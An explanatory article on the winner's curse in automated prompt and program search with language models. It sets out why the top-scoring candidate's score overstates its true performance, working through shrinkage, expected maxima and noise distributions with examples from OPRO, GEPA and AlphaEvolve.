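# The winner's curse in automated search: why the best-scoring prompt or program scores too high

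## Search loops and the scores they select on

The winner's curse in automated search is the tendency of a search's best-scoring result to do worse on new tasks than it did during the search. These searches use a large language model to write many versions of a prompt or computer program, score each version with an automatic test, and keep the one with the highest score. Engineers use such search loops to improve prompts, speed up code and look for new algorithms. Every score from a limited test contains some chance error, and picking the highest score favours versions whose error raised their score.

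Suppose a loop tries 1,000 prompts on the same 100 questions. The starting prompt answers 70 correctly, the best prompt answers 84, and the loop reports 84%. Once deployed, the best prompt will probably get fewer than 84% of users' questions right, but nobody can tell from the winning score alone whether the figure will be 82% or 70%.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OPRO, a method that asks a language model for eight new instructions at each step. It runs for 200 steps by default, so a run can produce up to 1,600 instructions. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, OPRO scored every instruction on the same random 3.5% of the 7,473 training problems, or about 260 questions. For each task in a second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, it used at most 50 questions. Accuracy on the questions that guided the search was often 5 to 20% higher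 than accuracy on the test questions. The best instructions still beat human-written ones on the GSM8K test by up to 8%, so a winning instruction can be a real improvement even when its score is inflated.

### The parts of a loop

A search loop has a proposer, an evaluator, a selection rule and a final report. The proposer, usually a language model, writes the candidates, which are the prompts, programs or outputs to be scored. The evaluator scores each candidate. It may be a set of questions with known answers, a run of the program, a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate an output. The selection rule determines which candidate the loop keeps or builds on. The final report is the number people read at the end, and it tends to be too high when it is the same score that was used to select the winner.

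*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt optimizer of this kind. GEPA splits its training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round it picks a parent from the prompts that score highest on at least one selection item, and runs it on a small batch of feedback examples. A language model then reads the transcripts, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt. If the rewrite beats its parent on the small batch, GEPA scores it on all the selection items and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection items. Agrawal and colleagues base their claims on accuracies from separate test questions rather than on that winning average.

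In program search, the candidate is a piece of code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that keeps a database of earlier programs and their scores. The system draws a parent and a few other programs from the database, puts them into a prompt, and asks a language model to edit the parent's code. The evaluator runs the edited program, which is then added to the database with its score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that hundreds to thousands of such cycles are typical. The user has to write the evaluator, even in the commercial version, where the service supplies the language models, the database and the component that builds the prompts (Google Cloud, *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*).

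Loops also differ in when they choose. Some choose once, from a fixed pool. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, writes a set of candidate instructions and then searches among them for the highest-scoring one. Others work in rounds, trying to improve an incumbent, which is the candidate the loop currently holds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies the simplest version. In each round, a model rewrites the current instruction four ways, and the best rewrite replaces it if it scores higher on the selection items. SkillOpt, which edits a file of written advice for a model, likewise accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far. GEPA also works in rounds, but it keeps many candidates that it can revise instead of one incumbent.

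With a fixed pool, a lucky score can only affect which candidate wins. In a round-by-round loop, it also becomes the score that later candidates have to beat, and it affects which candidates are generated, because the proposer starts from the last winner.

### True performance and inflation

The selection set is the set of test items on which the loop scores candidates to decide which one to keep. Papers also call it the validation or development set, and Yang and colleagues call theirs the training set. A held-out set contains only items not used to generate or choose candidates. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillOpt's selection set as held-out, which is fair in the sense that the model writing the edits does not learn from it. But the loop uses scores on those items to choose the winner, so they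 cannot serve as a neutral check on it.

A candidate's true performance is its average score over the whole range of tasks it is meant for. Hu and Tang write it as

f(c) = E[r(c, x)],

where c is the candidate, x is a task drawn at random from that range, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody observes f(c) directly. The score on a held-out set estimates it without bias, provided the held-out items come from the same range of tasks.

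A candidate's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its true performance, which is estimated by its held-out score. The overstatement of a gain is the improvement over the starting candidate on the selection set minus the improvement on held-out items. This equals the winner's inflation minus the starting candidate's inflation. In the invented example, suppose the winning prompt scores 75% on fresh questions and the starting prompt scores 71%. The winner's inflation is 84 − 75 = 9 points. The loop reported a gain of 14 points, but the real gain is 4, so the overstatement is 10. The overstatement is 1 point larger than the winner's inflation because the starting prompt happened to score 70% on the 100 selection questions, 1 point below its score on fresh questions.

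The two measures can differ by much more than that. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used program search to improve BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents in a text search. The evaluator used 12 datasets and held out 16 others. The score rose from 40.30 to 44.58 on the 12 and from 49.77 to 52.22 on the 16. Subtracting the final held-out score from the final search score gives an inflation of −7.6 points, which is meaningless because the held-out datasets are easier. BM25 itself scored 9.5 points higher on them. Subtracting the gains instead (4.28 − 2.45) gives an overstatement of about 1.8 points. Even that figure is not purely luck, since a change to a ranking formula can suit one group of datasets better than another.

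The gap between selection and held-out scores is easier to interpret when both sets contain the same kind of item. In one run by Giummarra and colleagues, SkillOpt gained 6.0 points on 50 selection problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, but only 0.4 points on the held-out problems, so nearly all of the apparent gain was overstatement.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things a reader might want from a reported score. One is a record of which candidate looked best on the items at hand, and the other is a forecast of how well the selected candidate would do on average if somebody ran the same search again with the same budget on a new sample of items and deployed the result. The forecast concerns the search procedure, while f(c) concerns one particular winner, and the winning score is a different quantity from both.

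### Where the noise comes from

A selection set is a sample, such as one hundred of the questions users might ask, and some samples happen to suit a given prompt better than others.

A model can also answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, even with the same prompt, because it samples its words at random. Yang and colleagues set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero when scoring instructions. This does not always remove the variation. Hu and Tang report that model outputs in their experiments were not exactly reproducible, although the rules for marking answers were deterministic. Serving problems add to the variation. In a run by Giummarra and colleagues on a locally hosted model, nine requests timed out during the evaluation of one SkillOpt result.

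A judge model can give the same answer different grades on different occasions. Novikov and colleagues allow grading by a language model for qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises users of the commercial version to compute the score itself deterministically rather than with a language model.

Some candidates involve randomness, such as programs that train a network or run a randomized search, and their results vary with the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. When AlphaEvolve looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, Novikov and colleagues ran each program from several seeds and scored both the best result and the share of seeds that reached it. The winner can also change with how the data are divided into selection and held-out items. Measured running times vary too, since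 the same program on the same machine rarely takes exactly the same time twice. AlphaEvolve was scored on measured running time when it tuned code for Google's TPU chips. Novikov and colleagues gave that search half of the input shapes they had collected from users and kept the other half for evaluation.

Repeating a measurement reduces only some of these sources of error. Running every prompt five times on the same 100 questions averages out much of the variation in outputs and grades, but the scores still depend on which 100 questions were chosen. Only adding more questions reduces that dependence.

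Some evaluators have almost no noise. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator for mathematical problems as deterministic code. When AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping, the count was exact. The mathematicians wanted the arrangement itself, so there were no new tasks on which it could score lower.

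### The size of the error

For right-or-wrong questions, the error from a finite sample has a simple formula. A candidate with true accuracy p scores 1 on a random item with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a quantity like that has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root:

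standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.7, the standard error is 11.5 percentage points for 16 items, 4.6 points for 100 and 2.9 points for 256. A prompt that is right 70% of the time will get from 8 to 14 of 16 questions right in about 95% of samples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. In the invented example, the winner's lead of 14 points over the starting prompt's 70% is about three standard errors. That would be impressive for a prompt chosen in advance but is far less so for the best of 1,000.

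Comparisons between two candidates are somewhat more precise when both answer the same items, because a hard question lowers both scores. Giummarra and colleagues give the standard error of the paired gain as σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation, across items, of the difference between the two scores. Only items that one candidate gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the gain. In Hu and Tang's runs, the variance of the difference was roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item. On 100 items, that gives a standard error of 1.7 to 4.5 points, compared with 6.5 points for two prompts of 70% accuracy tested on separate sets of 100. On 16 items, the standard error is 4 to 11 points, so a search that relies on a single comparison will often reject a change that truly adds two points or accept one that subtracts two.

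Larger selection sets cost more because every serious candidate is scored on every item. GEPA spends most of its budget on scoring candidates for selection, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest using smaller selection sets to reduce the cost further. But a smaller set increases the error in each score, and the loop can use the savings to score more candidates.

### Origin of the names

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions of offshore oil leases. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from the leases they won. Each company estimates how much oil a tract holds, the most optimistic estimate tends to produce the highest bid, and the winner overpays. In 1984 Harrison and March described the corresponding letdown after decisions in general and called it postdecision surprise. Smith and Winkler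 (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, coined that term for what happens when an analyst estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) uses both terms for the same bias in experiments that pick the best of several treatments. The word "curse" is a little misleading because, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out, the choice itself need not be bad, only the estimate that comes with it. Prompt and program search is closer to the analyst's problem than to the auction, because bidders all value the same tract, whereas the candidates in a search can differ in true performance. A high score in a search may therefore reflect merit as well as luck.

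## Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's curse can arise even when the test has no flaw. Suppose a loop scores each candidate on questions drawn at random from the tasks it is meant for. Any single candidate's score is then unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible draws of questions equals the candidate's true performance. The loop keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate is more likely to finish first when its score is above its true performance than when it is below. So a candidate's score is too high on average in the draws where it wins, even though it is correct on average over all draws.

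The effect appears even with two prompts tested on one question each. If each prompt has a 50% chance of answering correctly, independently of the other, then at least one is right in three cases out of four. The loop picks the higher scorer, so the winner's expected score is 0.75. Whichever prompt wins, its true performance is 0.5, so its score is inflated by 0.25 on average. The loser's expected score is 0.25, and the two scores still average 0.5, because selection doesn't change either score. The winner's score is too high because the winner tends to be the prompt that had better luck. The inflation shrinks with more questions, averaging 8.8 percentage points with 10 questions per prompt and 2.8 with 100.

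The size of the bias depends on whether the errors are independent. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces a similar example by Smith and Winkler, in which the estimates for two equally good options are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate, and so the top one, is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always go the same way, the top estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears. The same would hold for two wordings of a prompt that always get the same questions right.

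### Smith and Winkler's theorem

Smith and Winkler proved the general result in *The optimizer’s curse*: if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the top-ranked option is too high on average, or at best correct. Ben-Haim gives a proof in one line. Let w be the candidate with the highest score, b the candidate with the highest true performance, and f a candidate's true performance. Then

score(w) − f(w) ≥ score(w) − f(b) ≥ score(b) − f(b).

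The first step holds because no candidate's true performance exceeds that of b, and the second because no candidate's score exceeds that of w. The right side is the error in b's score, which averages zero because the choice of b doesn't depend on the scores. The left side is the winner's inflation, so its average is at least zero. That average is zero only if the truly best candidate always gets the top score, alone or in a tie.

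The proof assumes that each score was unbiased before selection. This assumption fails if the proposer has seen the selection items, or if those items come from easier tasks than the ones users will bring. The proof does not require bell-shaped errors, equal noise or independent candidates.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. To estimate the size, Smith and Winkler took three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. They call this gap the expected disappointment, and it grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If three equally good prompts were tested on separate sets of 100 questions, and each score had a standard error of 4.6 points, the winner's score would be about 3.9 points too high on average.

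### Regression to the mean

Candidates in a real search usually differ in true performance, so a high score is partly deserved. A simple model separates the two parts. Suppose the candidates' true performances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², and each score adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance e². The variance of the scores is then σ² = s² + e². The shrinkage factor is the share of that variance that comes from real differences:

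r = s²/σ².

Consider all candidates that score 10 points above the pool's average. Some are truly that good, and a few are even better but had bad luck. However, candidates near the average are more common than excellent ones, so the group contains more ordinary candidates with good luck than excellent ones with bad luck. The group's true performance is therefore, on average, less than 10 points above the pool's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

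The shrinkage factor measures how much less. Because the errors are independent of true performance, the covariance between a candidate's score and its true performance is s². The slope of the line that best predicts true performance from the score is this covariance divided by the variance of the scores, s²/σ², which is r. With normal distributions, the average true performance at each score lies exactly on that line:

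expected true performance = μ + r(score − μ).

If r is 0.6, candidates that score 10 points above average are truly 6 points above it.

For the winner, the remaining ingredient is how high the top score will be. Among N candidates, the highest score lies on average κ_N standard deviations above the mean, where κ_N, the expected maximum, grows slowly with N. This gives

winner's expected score = μ + σκ_N,

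winner's expected true performance = μ + rσκ_N,

inflation = (1 − r)σκ_N.

The term σκ_N is the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate. A fraction r of that lead is real, and the remaining 1 − r is luck. Hu and Tang derive the same result for a round of rewrites that all compete with one incumbent. The incumbent's error affects every comparison equally, so it doesn't change which rewrite comes first. Hu and Tang note that breeders have long used this relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit, and they found that it roughly fits real prompts.

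The table shows how much the excess in the winner's score depends on r. It compares three invented pools of 1,000 prompts, each with an expected top score of 84%. Every prompt is tested on 100 questions, which gives its score a standard error of 4.6 points. For pools of this size, κ_N is about 3.24.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy (s) | Shrinkage factor (r) | Pool's average accuracy (μ) | Winner's expected true accuracy | Inflation |
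|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 14.9 points |
| 6 points | 0.63 | 59.5% | 74.9% | 9.1 points |
| 12 points | 0.87 | 42.4% | 78.7% | 5.3 points |

In the first pool the prompts are all equally good, so the winner is no better than a prompt picked at random. In the third pool, most of the winner's lead comes from its being a better prompt. The winning score is the same in all three pools, so an engineer cannot tell from that score alone which kind of pool produced it. The average and spread of the losing scores differ between the pools, so a loop that keeps all its scores can use them to estimate μ and r and correct the winner's score.

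The inflation can also be written as e²κ_N/σ, which shows how a larger test reduces it. Quadrupling the number of questions halves e. If most of the variation in scores is noise, σ also falls by almost half, and the inflation falls by about half. If most of the variation comes from real differences, σ hardly changes and the inflation falls to about a quarter.

### A biased report and a bad choice

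The top scorer can still be the best choice even though its score is inflated. If every candidate has the same noise, the formula shrinks all the scores towards the same mean by the same factor. As long as r is above zero, their order stays the same, so the top scorer still has the highest expected true performance. Hu and Tang prove more generally that, to gain the most from a single decision, a loop should take the candidate with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected true performance given all the scores.

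The prompt with the highest score may not be the best one in the pool. *Valuing Winners* therefore distinguishes the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the chosen option from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option available. In the second pool of the table, the best of the 1,000 prompts has an expected true accuracy of 78.9%. The loop chooses a prompt that scores 84% but has a true accuracy of 74.9%, so the score is inflated by 9.1 points. Of these, 5.1 are the gap between the score and the best prompt's accuracy, and the other 4.0 are the gap between the best prompt's accuracy and the chosen prompt's. A perfect correction of the score would remove all 9.1 points of inflation, but choosing a more accurate prompt would require a more accurate test.

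With unequal noise, the choice itself can be wrong. Suppose true accuracies in a pool average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Prompt A gets 17 of 20 questions right, or 85%. Prompt B gets 390 of 500 right, or 78%. The standard error is about 10.2 points on 20 questions and 2.0 points on 500, so r is 0.19 for A and 0.86 for B. The expected true accuracies are

A: 70 + 0.19 × 15 = 72.9%,

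B: 70 + 0.86 × 8 = 76.9%.

A has the higher score, but B is the better choice by 4 points. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting for online experiments at Meta. Each experiment's standard error determines how far its estimate moves towards the prior mean, which is the average expected before seeing the data.

Lightly tested candidates are also more likely to win because their scores are noisier. In a pool of 100 equally good prompts, half tested on 20 questions and half on 500, the top score will almost always belong to a prompt tested on 20. GEPA avoids this problem in its final choice because it scores every prompt in the pool on all the selection items. Other systems save money by testing in stages. According to Hu and Tang, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, evaluates its versions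 on progressively larger sets of tasks. A ranking that mixes scores from different stages would favour versions that got lucky on a small set. Even when every test has the same length, a program whose results vary widely between seeds is more likely to get one outstanding score than a steadier program with the same average.

### When the inflation is large, small or absent

If all candidates are equally good, r is zero and the winner's whole lead is luck. The inflation is eκ_N, the most that the model allows for a given level of noise. Picking the winner does no harm, since any other candidate would have done as well, but the loop reports an improvement that isn't real. Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst case in a sense, because no one could tell the options apart even with perfect estimates.

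Real differences that are large compared with the noise reduce the inflation, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They spaced the true values of their three options evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and kept the standard deviation of the errors at 1. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced the original figures after a reader found an error in the simulation:

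| Spacing (Δ) | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The 2006 figures match the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option. That gap leaves out the value lost when the analyst chooses a worse option. At a spacing of 1, the analyst picks the best option almost three times out of four, but the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

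The even spacing of the true values also makes the inflation look small. If the three true values are instead random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives an inflation of 0.27, about four times the 0.07 in the last row. Random draws sometimes put two good options close together, and then which one scores higher depends on luck. This often happens in a search that has already discarded its bad candidates, because the remaining ones are close in true value even if the original pool varied widely.

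Some searches have no inflation, however many candidates they try. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) keep training a language model on a single problem while it searches for a solution. One of their targets was Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where a step function that meets certain conditions proves an upper bound on an unknown constant, and the aim is to make that bound as small as possible. Their method made 25,600 attempts and returned the best, which lowered the bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. This score is exact and is itself the goal, like AlphaEvolve's count of touching spheres, so in the formula e is zero and r is one. If the scores had been noisy, picking the best of 25,600 would have inflated the result considerably.

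Even an exactly calculated score comes from a sample if the program will be used on other data. The same work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues includes a search for programs that remove noise from measurements of single cells, scored by their mean squared error. A computer can calculate that error exactly for a given dataset, but a biologist who wants to use the program on other cells needs to know how well it works on data that the search never scored.

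In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answers, where one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. The score of a model with 50% accuracy varies by about 5 questions from one random set of 100 to the next, so the 2-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better. If a loop tried 1,000 deterministic candidates, all with a true accuracy of 50% and with independent errors, the best would score about 66. Rerunning it on the same questions would give the same score, so a repeatable score can be as inflated as a noisy one.

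Whether data noise counts depends on what the test is for. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance. A learner who only has to pass that test needs only the answers to those questions. Similarly, data noise does not count for a prompt written to process one fixed archive of documents if the loop can score it on the whole archive. If the prompt must also handle next month's documents, the archive is only a sample and data noise counts.

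Heuristics for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, show the distinction in program search. Counting the containers involves no error, but a heuristic is meant to work on new items. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) notes that one heuristic from FunSearch, an earlier program search by Google DeepMind, was judged on four datasets with only 20 problem instances per class. The study ran five heuristics written by language models on 6,064 instances from 12 varied datasets. A heuristic could score lower on such a collection because it was lucky on its 20 instances, because it suits only the kind of instance it evolved on, or both. Testing it on new instances of the original kind would isolate the effect of luck.

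### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians deny that selection calls for any correction. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, discusses the best-known version of the argument, which Philip Dawid published in 1994. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. The posterior takes account of all the scores, and the scores already show which candidate won, so being told that it won should not change the estimate.

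Senn illustrated this with a simulation. He drew ten true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and gave each an observed value with an error variance of 4, so r was 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. In half of the 1,000 runs he kept one of the ten pairs at random, and in the other half he kept the pair with the highest observed value. The slope of true value on observed value was 0.19 for the random pairs and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed values, but a given observed value predicted the same true value in both groups.

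The same is true of the formula for a candidate's expected true performance, μ + r(score − μ), which does not contain N. If an engineer knows μ and r, a prompt that scores 84% has the same expected true performance whether it was the best of 10 or the best of 1,000. Testing more candidates tends to raise the top score, and with it the average inflation, but the number tested doesn't change the estimate once the score is known. The objection therefore applies to the posterior mean, which shrinkage has already lowered, not to the raw score, which is still inflated.

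Mudd and colleagues prove that selection does not bias posterior means when each true effect is drawn separately from the prior and selection depends only on the data. They also simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with a statistically significant gain. Among these, the raw estimates were too high on average, while the errors of the posterior means centred on zero.

This result depends on the prior being right. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) explains how much knowledge an ordinary normal prior assumes. He drew samples of different sizes from such a prior and compared them with its curve. Samples of 10 and 100 true values reproduced the curve poorly, and even 1,000 gave only a fair fit. Claiming to know the whole curve therefore means claiming as much knowledge as one would get from measuring a huge number of candidates almost perfectly. The Bayesian can ignore the scores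 of nine competitors because they add nothing to that much knowledge. An engineer with 20 new prompts has no such knowledge and has to learn μ and r largely from those 20 scores.

A very wide prior makes the problem worse, though it may look cautious. Under such a prior, enormous differences between candidates are plausible, so r is close to one and the posterior mean is almost the raw score. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses Dawid's example of an analyst who reports a measurement with a standard deviation of 1 only when it is positive. With a very wide prior, the analyst's estimate is almost equal to the measurement. That works well if the true value is large, since the measurement would have been positive anyway. If the true value is zero, the reported measurements average 0.8.

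The prior can also be wrong in the other direction. When Mudd and colleagues assumed an average effect of zero but simulated larger ones, a single shrinkage factor pulled the estimates down too far. It also did so when a few effects were much larger than expected under a normal distribution, and in the most extreme cases the shrunken estimates were worse than the raw ones. In a prompt search, this error would mean discounting a much better prompt's high score as luck.

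Candidates that resemble each other cause another difficulty. Senn repeated his simulation with true values that came in families, like chemical variants of one drug, so that members of a family shared half of their variance. This time the slopes for winners and random pairs differed. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculated the exact size of the difference. In Senn's set-up, a winner with an observed value of 3.25 has an expected true value of 0.65 if the analyst considers only its own score and multiplies it by 0.2. The expected value falls to 0.40 if the analyst also considers that the score was the highest of ten, because nine lower scores from the same family suggest that the family is not especially good.

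Rewrites of one prompt form such a family, but they also share errors when the loop tests them on the same questions. Lu and Deng show that ignoring the selection makes the estimate too high if the candidates have more in common in their true performance than in their errors, too low if the reverse holds, and unbiased if the two are equal. An analyst can avoid the bias in every case by using all the scores with the right prior, but that prior has to describe how similar the candidates are as well as how good they are.

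Selection matters even to a strict Bayesian when all the results come from one candidate. Senn imagines a researcher who takes 200 measurements of a single treatment, splits them at random into ten groups of 20 and reports only the group with the highest average. All ten averages estimate the same true value, so the nine unreported groups contain direct evidence about it, and a reader who is not told of them will be misled. An engineer who tests one prompt on ten batches of questions and reports only the best batch does the same thing. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) credits Mandel and Rinott with showing that, in repeated yes-or-no experiments, selection affects the inference when every experiment has the same success rate but not when each rate is drawn separately from the prior.

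Dawid himself does not recommend relying on a prior chosen for convenience. In a comment on Senn's 2013 article, he warned that choosing what to estimate after looking at the data, especially by picking the best result, can make the answer far more sensitive to the prior. A standard prior may then give conclusions that nobody should believe.

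## How the inflation grows with the number of candidates

In the normal model, the winner's inflation is (1 − r)σκ_N, where κ_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. The number of candidates N affects the inflation only through κ_N.

### The expected maximum

All N draws fall below a height x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and the average of that density is

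κ_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the formula for any rank, along with code that evaluates it numerically. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results for up to 200 draws and compares a dozen methods.

| Candidates (N) | κ_N | √(2 ln N) | Excess over κ_N | Corrected approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
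| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% | 3.87 |

Many papers use √(2 ln N) in place of κ_N, because the largest of N draws should lie near the value that one draw in N exceeds. The normal curve falls off as exp(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives x = √(2 ln N). Each tenfold increase in N adds 4.6 to x², so x grows by less each time.

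苏 (2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, gives a short proof that the average can never exceed this value. For any positive t,

exp(t E[max]) ≤ E[exp(t max)] ≤ N exp(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The proof does not assume independence, so the bound also holds for candidates with correlated errors, as *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) notes.

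As an estimate, though, √(2 ln N) is too high at any practical N. The chance that a normal draw exceeds x is roughly exp(−x²/2) divided by 2.5x, and the approximation drops the divisor. Only about one draw in 10,000 exceeds 3.72, the value it gives for N = 1,000. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) states the next term of the expansion, which is to subtract

(ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577.

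The last column of the table includes this term and is within 1% of κ_N for 1,000 or more candidates. Small pools need the exact value. For the four rewrites per round in Hu and Tang's loops, κ_N is 1.03, but the approximation gives 1.67.

### One search at different sizes

Suppose the prompts in a pool have an average true accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of s = 2 points, and the loop tests each prompt on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is e = 4.6 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of σ = √(4 + 21) = 5 points, and the shrinkage factor is r = 4/25 = 0.16. With 1,000 prompts, the winner's expected score is 70 + 5 × 3.24 = 86.2%, but its expected true accuracy is 70 + 0.16 × 16.2 = 72.6%.

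| Candidates | Questions each | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true accuracy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 77.7% | 71.2% | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 82.5% | 72.0% | 10.5 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 86.2% | 72.6% | 13.6 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 89.3% | 73.1% | 16.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.5% | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 76.2% | 74.1% | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 78.0% | 75.2% | 2.8 points |
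| 10,000 | 1,000 | 79.5% | 76.2% | 3.3 points |

When each prompt is tested on 100 questions, going from 10 prompts to 10,000 raises the winning score by 11.6 points but the winner's true accuracy by only 1.9. A chart of the best score so far would show steady progress, but 84% of the increase would come from luck. Zhang and Zhao (2026) conclude in *Winning by Peeking* that a system that reports the maximum of its own test scores will seem to benefit more from extra computing time than it does.

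Using ten times as many questions reduces the inflation far more than testing a tenth as many candidates. With 1,000 prompts, going from 100 questions to 1,000 raises r to 0.66 and cuts the inflation from 13.6 points to 2.8. The extra questions also make it more likely that the search picks a good prompt. The best of 10 prompts tested on 1,000 questions is about as good as the best of 1,000 prompts tested on 100, and finding it takes a tenth as many model runs.

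These figures are averages over many searches. In a single search with 1,000 prompts and 100 questions, the top score is typically within about 2 points of 86%, and the winner's true accuracy is within about 2 points of 72.6%. The low shrinkage factor is realistic for small tests. Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite of each round by its score on 16 items. On held-out items, its lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its lead on those 16, depending on the model and task.

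### The shape of the noise

κ_N grows slowly because the tails of the normal curve thin out very quickly. Other kinds of noise behave differently. The next table gives the average lead of the top score over the mean, in standard deviations, when all candidates are equally good. In the power-law column, the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³.

| Candidates | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
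|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 32.0 |

The growth rate depends on the tail of the noise, because the largest of N noise values is typically near the level that a single value exceeds with probability 1/N. An exponential tail e^(−x) equals 1/N at x = ln N, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds 2.3 standard deviations to the lead. A tail of 1/x³ equals 1/N at the cube root of N, so each tenfold increase roughly doubles the lead. Uniform noise has a hard upper limit, so the lead stops growing once some candidate's noise is close to that limit.

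Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which limits the inflation. Suppose each prompt has a true accuracy of 95% and is tested on 20 questions. The formula for normally distributed scores puts the best of ten at 102.5%. In fact, each prompt has a 36% chance of a perfect score, so at least one of the ten will almost certainly get one. The inflation is then 5 points, and testing more prompts cannot increase it.

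Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how the 100% ceiling on accuracy affects the inflation. They scored eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model on four benchmarks, along with several pools of small classifiers, and then redrew the test items 20,000 times for each design. In three classifier pools, all eight candidates were more than 95% accurate. With eight items per candidate, the top score in these pools exceeded the best candidate's true accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 points, while a model using normal distributions with the same variances predicted 7.6 to 7.9. The normal model's predictions were more accurate for larger tests. Across all the pools, the measured excess was typically 60% of the prediction with 16 items in total and 96% with 1,024.

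A score can have heavy tails only if it is unbounded. Suppose a loop measures speed-up by timing the old version of a program alongside each candidate and dividing the old version's time by the candidate's. If the machine stalls while the old version is running, the candidate falsely appears much faster, and the more candidates the loop times, the more likely such a stall determines the winner. Averaging over repeated runs helps less than usual, because one stall can dominate the average. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* simulates draws from a log-normal distribution, which is common when quantities multiply together. The largest of 10,000 draws averages 49.7, about 22 standard deviations above the mean.

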